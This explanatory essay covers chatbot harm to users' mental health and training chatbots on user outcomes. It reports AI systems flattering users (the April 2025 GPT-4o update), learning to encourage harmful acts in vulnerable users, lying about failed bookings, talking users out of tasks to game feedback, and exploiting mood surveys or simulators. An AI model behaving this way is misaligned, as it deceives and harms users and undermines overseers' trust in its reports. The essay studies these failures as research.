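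Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what can still be said when the assumptions fail. Take 20,000 users, half of whom received the reply. Three of the recipients came to harm, and two of the others. The researchers also need to know how many of the 20,000 would have come to harm if *nobody* had received the reply, which an experiment could estimate. If the reply never protects anyone, the probability of causation is then

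(number harmed − number who would have been harmed if nobody had received the reply) / number of recipients harmed

| Recipients who would have been harmed anyway | Total harmed if nobody had received the reply | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (5 − 3) / 3 = 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | (5 − 4) / 3 = 1/3 |
| 3 | 5 | (5 − 5) / 3 = 0 |

The middle row is the case without confounding. The bottom row is a real possibility for chatbots, because the people who receive replies that go along with their despair are mostly people who were already in despair. The records are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether a plaintiff should win.

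The other assumption, that the reply never protects anyone, is doubtful too. A blunt reply might push one user towards harm and shock another into calling a friend. Without this assumption, but still with no confounding, Tian and Pearl can only give a range:

max(0, (R1 − R0) / R1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − R0) / R1)

With risks of 3 and 2 in 10,000, the range runs from one third to 1. The upper end applies if the reply protected the two people who would otherwise have come to harm and harmed three others who would have been fine. The reply would then have caused all three cases, even though the total rose by only one.

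For harms this rare, the upper limit on the probability that the reply caused the harm is always 1. Sound data on risks can therefore show that a reply probably caused the harm, if it more than doubles the risk, but they can't show that it probably didn't unless the reply protects nobody from that harm. A reply with no average effect could still have caused every case of harm among the people who received it.

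In practice, courts don't have these figures for any chatbot reply. Even without confounding, an experiment would need about 400,000 people per group to detect a difference between 2 and 3 in 10,000. A developer who suspects that a reply causes deaths should also stop sending it rather than test it.

### Acting before anyone knows the rate

Case evidence is most useful for showing that something can happen. A single authentic transcript is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot never discourages users from confiding in their families. Case evidence can also suggest how a reply might do harm, for example by agreeing with a delusion, and researchers can then look for that behaviour in other real or simulated conversations.

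It is much worse at showing how often harm happens. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper in JMIR Mental Health that links extensive emotional use of chatbots to worse symptoms and self-harm, but also to short-term reductions in loneliness. Her headline describes chatbots as "causing" the harms, which a link alone can't establish.

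Doctors have sometimes recognised a dangerous drug from a handful of cases. In 1961 reports of babies with severely shortened limbs were enough to raise the alarm about thalidomide, largely because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. Depression, delusions and suicide have many other causes, so a few cases among chatbot users are weaker evidence of harm than the thalidomide cases were.

Developers need less proof than a court does, though. A plaintiff who could show only a one-in-three chance that a reply contributed to a death would lose the lawsuit, but that chance is more than enough reason for a developer to change the reply if a safer one would serve users as well. The decision is harder when the precaution itself could hurt people. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. Nolan reports that lawyers for families suing the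 company worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had come to depend on the chatbots.

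## Training a chatbot on what happens to its users

A developer can change how its chatbot replies without proof that a reply harmed someone, but it needs a training target. At present, that target is largely people's judgement of a reply when they read it. An *outcome label*, a measured later result for the user, might replace or supplement that judgement.

### How a reward model works

Nobody can judge every reply a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict people's judgements:

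1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same history, and a person picks the better one.
2. The reward model learns to score replies so that the ones people pick tend to score higher. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.
3. The chatbot writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

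An outcome label would replace the rater's choice between A and B in the first step. The developer would compare how people felt the evening after receiving one reply or the other.

A developer can also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company considers, among other things, whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and that the weight it gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

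### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote that explanation after an update to GPT-4o went wrong. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits a suggestion by the newsletter Interconnects that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Paid raters who judge replies to other people's prompts have less reason to enjoy the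 flattery, because it isn't aimed at them.

The tests before release had looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users had liked it.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is an improvement, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that was gradually replacing their friends.

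### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown that training on approval could have much worse effects. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and some gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them.

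The chatbot learned to encourage those users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from cues in their descriptions. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The researchers designed these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how common such people are, but it does show that a chatbot can learn to single them out if they exist.

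A second setting comes closer to training on outcomes. Simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and push users to try it. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it illustrates a real problem. Waiting for an outcome helps only if the developer waits long enough for the harm to appear.

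The researchers also tried filtering out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one setting it made the manipulation subtler. A chatbot that booked travel had learned to lie about failed bookings. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

### What developers have reported since

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Its October report, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced by 65 to 80% the share of replies that fell short of its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with those standards rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts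 about suicide.

These are large improvements in what ChatGPT writes, but they don't show whether its users fared better. OpenAI also says it built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its earlier models handled badly, so the error rates aren't typical of ordinary conversations.

In 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In its internal tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. User approval in those chats would therefore have given OpenAI no reason to adopt them.

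### How often the better reply wins

Suppose a developer did use outcomes. It finds two similar users, sends A to one and B to the other, and labels the reply whose recipient feels better the next evening as the better reply. Let B really be better, by d standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the person who received B does better with probability

Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and the √2 appears because both users' outcomes vary. The last column shows how many such pairs of users are needed for a majority vote to identify the better reply 97% of the time.

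| True difference | Better reply gets the better outcome | Pairs of users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 52.8% | 1,150 |
| 0.01 SD | 50.3% | 115,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 50.03% | 11.5 million |

At 0.01 SD, the label is hardly better than a coin toss, while human raters agree with each other far more often than chance. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, asked three licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to compare 200 pairs of counselling replies. One reply in each pair came from a counselling case, and a language model wrote the other with a deliberate flaw. The practitioners picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and all three agreed on 84%. If three independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time, the same accuracy the table gives for 115,000 pairs of users.

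Raters would agree less about two sensible replies without a planted flaw. But even if each rater were right only 65% of the time, about 37 raters would be enough.

The comparison favours raters too much in one respect, because it counts them as right when they pick the reply that experts prefer. Experts can share a mistaken belief about what helps, and adding more experts wouldn't correct it. Raters' judgments may therefore be quite precise without measuring what helps users. Outcomes do measure that, though very noisily.

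### The argument from averages

The best response to these figures is that training needs only the average effect of each kind of reply over many conversations, not a correct label for every reply.

In one simple training method, the developer makes every reply in a conversation slightly more likely if the outcome was better than average, and slightly less likely if it was worse. If a user feels better because a friend called, training will make some useless replies more likely, but another user's bad day will make similar replies less likely. Over enough conversations, these effects of luck cancel out. Because the chatbot chooses its replies partly at random, the effects of users' hidden traits cancel out too, for the reason given in the discussion of chat records.

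This argument is correct, so a label with 50.3% accuracy is not useless. But it applies only to a chatbot learning from its own randomly chosen replies. A reward model that learns to predict outcomes from old transcripts can be badly wrong about which replies help. Helpline numbers go mostly to people who are doing badly, so the model may learn that a helpline number predicts a bad outcome. Training the chatbot against that model would teach it to stop giving the number. To avoid this, the developer has to compare replies that the chatbot could have sent to the same person, using either an experiment or a log of unsent replies.

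Four practical problems remain, and they are not equally serious.

Variance is the easiest problem for a large company to manage. In the earlier example, a user receives 280 replies in a month, each randomly one of two kinds whose effects differ by 0.001 SD. Training on outcomes from 1,000 users would move the chatbot towards the better kind only about 60% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time with 110,000 users.

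Delay is harder to overcome. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's replies somewhat, so new outcomes have to be measured. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* describes a method that used 80 steps with simulated users. If measuring real outcomes took four weeks per step, 80 steps would take more than six years. A developer could use fewer, larger steps, or train a reward model on one round of outcomes and use it to train the chatbot. But as the chatbot changed, the reward model would have to score replies unlike any it was trained on.

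Missing outcomes are even worse, because the errors they cause don't cancel out. If a kind of reply drives unhappy users away, the average rises among those who still answer, as with the annoyed users who ignored a follow-up question. Training would then favour that kind of reply, and more data would reinforce the mistake.

The fourth problem is *credit assignment*, deciding how much each reply contributed to the final result. If ten replies share one score, a clumsy reply gets the same credit as the nine good ones. If the replies contribute equally to the variation in that score and nothing else affects it, the developer needs about ten times as many conversations as if each reply had its own score. With real people, though, sharing a score adds little noise, since most of the variation in their mood comes from the rest of their lives. Credit assignment therefore matters more in simulations,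 where nothing outside the chat affects the simulated user's mood.

### A trial that optimised mood

One randomised trial has tested whether a program can improve people's mental health by learning from their mood. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,121 American adults who used StayWell, a 60-day texting programme that asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 9 every day.

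The researchers assigned people to three groups. In the adaptive group, an algorithm chose each day whether to send a message, when to send it, and which of six kinds of advice to include, such as planning something pleasant or questioning a harsh thought. It made these choices to maximise the mood rating that StayWell requested three hours after the message. The second group received messages at random, and the third received only the mood questions. In all, 949 people completed the final questionnaires.

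| | Adaptive | Random | Mood questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-8) | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

The adaptive group improved most, but chance could explain the difference on depression (p = 0.234) and, less easily, on anxiety (p = 0.053). On depression, it improved 0.64 points more than the random-message group (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 1.4). If that is the true difference, a trial would need about 900 people per group to detect it reliably, nearly three times as many as this one had.

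The algorithm also had little data to learn from. It had 19 options each day (six kinds of message at three times of day, or no message), so in 60 days it could try each about three times. It learned separately for each person, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that pooling people's data might have worked better. The algorithm would then have learned what helps on average, in line with the argument from averages.

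Among people with mild symptoms, depression scores fell 1.18 points more with adaptive messages than with random ones. The researchers examined this subgroup only after a disappointing main result, so the finding is little more than a reason to run another trial.

The groups may also not have been fully comparable. The researchers removed 97 people from the adaptive group because a coding error kept them from getting the messages as intended. That still left 378 people, compared with 377 and 366 in the other groups, so the adaptive group seems to have been about a quarter larger at first. Such a gap is unlikely to arise by chance under equal random assignment. If the researchers recruited replacements later, those people may have differed from the rest. The adaptive group also started out slightly more depressed, and people who start with worse symptoms tend to improve more.

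The third group received no advice, yet their depression scores fell by about a quarter. Labeling replies by how much users recover can therefore credit the replies with improvement they didn't cause. A developer who saw only the adaptive group would have attributed its whole fall of 3.14 points to the messages.

### Gaming real outcomes

StayWell's algorithm could choose only among messages that people had written and checked. A chatbot that can write anything has many more ways to raise a score without helping the user.

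A chatbot trained on users' reported mood could learn to cheer them up just before the survey. If the mood question always arrives at eight in the evening, training may favour compliments at a quarter to eight, even if their effect wears off by nine. Asking at random times or hiding the schedule from the chatbot makes this harder. One compliment is less likely to change a user's answers to a questionnaire about their symptoms over the past two weeks, but the developer has to wait longer for the results.

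The chatbot could also steer away people who are likely to do badly, much as the travel chatbot talked users out of bookings that might fail. A few cold replies would be enough to make a despairing user leave. The obvious precaution is to follow up with everyone who began a conversation, including those who left. Some of them won't answer, and the developer has to decide how to count them. Ignoring missing answers rewards the chatbot for losing unhappy users, while counting them as bad outcomes rewards it for keeping people talking so that they stay available for the survey.

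The average may also rise while a few people get much worse. If a new style of reply helps 98% of users by 0.01 SD and harms the other 2% by 0.3 SD, the average still rises by about 0.004 SD, and training will reinforce the style. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on the share of users who clearly deteriorate.

### Short-term substitutes

Since waiting is the main obstacle to using distal outcomes, a developer could try to predict them from proximal ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this in *The Surrogate Index*. Researchers use older data to learn how several short-term results together predict the long-term one. They then measure only the short-term results in a new experiment and compare the predicted long-term results between the experiment's groups. In a Californian job-training experiment, a year and a half of employment data would have been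 enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

For a chatbot, the index might combine the next evening's mood, sleep that week and contact with friends into a prediction of depression a month later. Using several measures is better than using mood alone, because a reply that keeps someone chatting until three in the morning would lower the sleep part of the index.

The method requires the treatment to affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, which is the surrogacy condition described for simulated users. Training can break that condition even if it held before. Suppose that in old data each extra point of evening mood predicts a depression score 0.3 points lower a month later, mainly because people feel better after seeing friends or solving a problem. If a chatbot learns to raise evening mood by a point through flattery, the index still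 predicts a 0.3-point benefit, even though the users' mood rose without their seeing friends or solving a problem.

The developer would have to keep checking the index against real monthly outcomes, especially after each round of training. StayWell was in effect a small test of such a substitute, since its algorithm optimized for daily mood while the researchers measured symptoms at the end. The result does not show whether better daily ratings would have led to lower symptom scores.

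### Simulated feelings as rewards

Simulated users can provide an outcome immediately, and they never skip a survey. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model through conversations with a simulated person whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changed after every reply. The reward for a conversation of T turns was

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. If the simulated person finished at 80, the whole conversation earned 0.8, whichever replies had helped.

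The trained model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test that used the same kind of simulated user. Little of that gain seems to carry over to other tests. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the trained model a separate test of emotional intelligence, where it scored 61.8 and the untrained model scored 60.1. The best of eight runs of the untrained model scored 61.6. The difference between the gains on the two tests is large, though PERM is a rival method and a language model judged this test too.

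The need-aware method, which used 80 training steps, handles credit assignment more directly. It tries four candidate replies, resetting the simulated user to the same state before each, and continues each conversation for a few turns. It scores each reply by the improvement that follows. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because one turn missed delayed effects and three added too much noise from later replies.

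The method scores emotional relief and progress in thinking about the problem separately, with weights that depend on what the simulated user needs at that moment. If one score rises and the other falls, it weights them equally to keep a gain in one from making up for harm in the other. This only partly works, since a reply that raises the emotional score by 10 points and lowers the thinking score by 8 still earns a reward of 1.

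With either method, the chatbot can learn whatever works on the simulator. Over thousands of attempts, it will learn to use any phrase that reliably lifts the simulated mood. RLVER varied its simulated people's personalities and goals to reduce this risk, but one language model still played all of them. The problem is worse if simulated patients cheer up too easily, as the earlier evidence suggests.

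Simulated data may be more useful as a starting point. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict how people would respond to programmes for quitting smoking and coping with stress. It then used data from four real studies to test what an algorithm learned from those predictions. The predictions were useful when no real data existed and about as good as human raters' predictions, but both were less useful than data on real behaviour.

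### Judgement in hindsight

Another approach keeps human judgement but asks for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots in two ways, using a language model as the judge. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the advice. The other learned from ratings given after the judge had seen a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. In an experiment with 200 people, the results were:

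| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence that judgement in hindsight can correct a serious fault in immediate approval ratings.

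The simulated outcomes were also hard to game. The program that simulated them didn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could not improve an outcome by lying about a television. This protection mostly disappears in emotional support, where the outcome is the user's state of mind and the chatbot's words are supposed to change it. A simulator that ignored those words could not predict their effect, but it could still check facts, such as whether a helpline the chatbot recommended is open at two in the morning.

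A developer could instead ask the woman a week later whether reply B had helped. She would know more than she did that night, but she still couldn't know how she would have felt after reply A. If her partner had come back on the Thursday, she might remember every reply more fondly. A chatbot could exploit this by reminding users how much progress they had made together.

### Criteria written by experts

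In OpenAI's work with clinicians, experts instead describe what a good reply does, and a model scores replies against that description. Each reply gets its own score immediately, and nobody has to follow up with the user.

PERM is a research version of this approach that takes its criteria from a psychological theory of empathy. A language model scores how well the chatbot understands the user, how well it expresses that understanding and how the user is likely to receive it. PERM combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single weak score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.43 instead of 0.73. PERM also deducts points for repetition and flattery. It scored 66.6 on the test where RLVER scored 61.8.

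Reward models don't always apply such standards correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 of them on counselling replies. The best ranked the counsellor's reply above a flawed one in 86% of pairs. When there were four flawed replies, the best picked out the counsellor's 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These errors matter because a chatbot produces many candidate replies during training, and any flawed one that the reward model ranks highly will become more common.

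The models were better at spotting a judgemental or inattentive therapist than at spotting harms that build up, such as a client losing hope. A developer who trains on these scores would correct rude replies sooner than replies that slowly discourage people. The benchmark also uses the counsellor's replies as the correct answers, but the cases were partly synthetic and nobody knows whether those replies led to better outcomes.

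A chatbot can satisfy the wording of written criteria without serving their purpose. If the criteria reward mentioning professional help, it may add a helpline number to every reply to a sad message, even when the user will feel brushed off. Experts who notice this can revise the criteria, which is easier than finding out why a mood score has risen.

### Using outcomes to choose between versions

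Outcomes are more practical for setting the weight of each reward. A developer could train four versions of its chatbot with different weights on approval and expert criteria, randomly assign users to them and compare the users' wellbeing after a month. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions requires about 1,600 people per version.

This method supplements approval. No individual reply needs an outcome label, and the chatbot never trains directly on the survey, so it has far fewer opportunities to learn to game the survey. A version that drives away unhappy users could still score best unless the developer follows up with every user. The best of four noisy results will also look better than it is, so the developer should test the winning version again on new users.

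It is uncertain whether such a test would have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI tests new versions on a small group of users, looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Asking those users about their mood in the first few days might have made flattery look beneficial. Measuring their relationships or symptoms several weeks later would have been more likely to reveal a problem, but only if the company had been willing to delay the release.

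### Consent and privacy

StayWell's participants gave informed consent before they joined, and a university ethics board approved the trial. Participants could leave by texting "STOP", as 54 people did, and received $20 for completing the final survey. Users of a commercial chatbot who have only accepted its terms of service have agreed to much less. They may not expect the company to ask about their symptoms, link the answers to their messages and train a product on both.

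A developer should ask users to consent separately to follow-up questions, randomised replies and training, because someone may accept the first and refuse the others. It should also explain what the chatbot is being trained to improve. A grieving man may not want a program to raise his mood tonight, even if most people would. Because volunteers may respond differently from people who refuse, a chatbot trained on volunteers' data may suit everyone else less well.

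Asking people how they feel also creates a duty to read the answers. StayWell's software searched messages for words such as "die" and produced 20 alerts, which staff reviewed within a day. Nineteen were false, including one set off by "San Diego". The other came from a participant who replied to a tip about improving their mood and wrote that maybe they could just die. A researcher checked that they were safe and sent crisis line numbers. At the same rate, a million users would produce about 18,000 alerts in two months. Roughly 900 of those would be genuine, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case.

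Outcome labels are sensitive because they connect a named account to a weeks-long record of someone's mental health. The European Union's data protection law treats health information as a special category, which companies can generally use only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. Even where the law is looser, such records could leak or end up in court, as chat transcripts already have.

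To compare versions of a chatbot, the developer only needs to store which version each person used and their later score, but a reward model that learns from outcomes also needs the text of the conversation. If a user later withdraws, the developer can delete their messages and ratings, but can't easily remove what the chatbot has already learned from them. Waiting a few weeks before training on anyone's data would be fairer, because it would give people time to change their minds.
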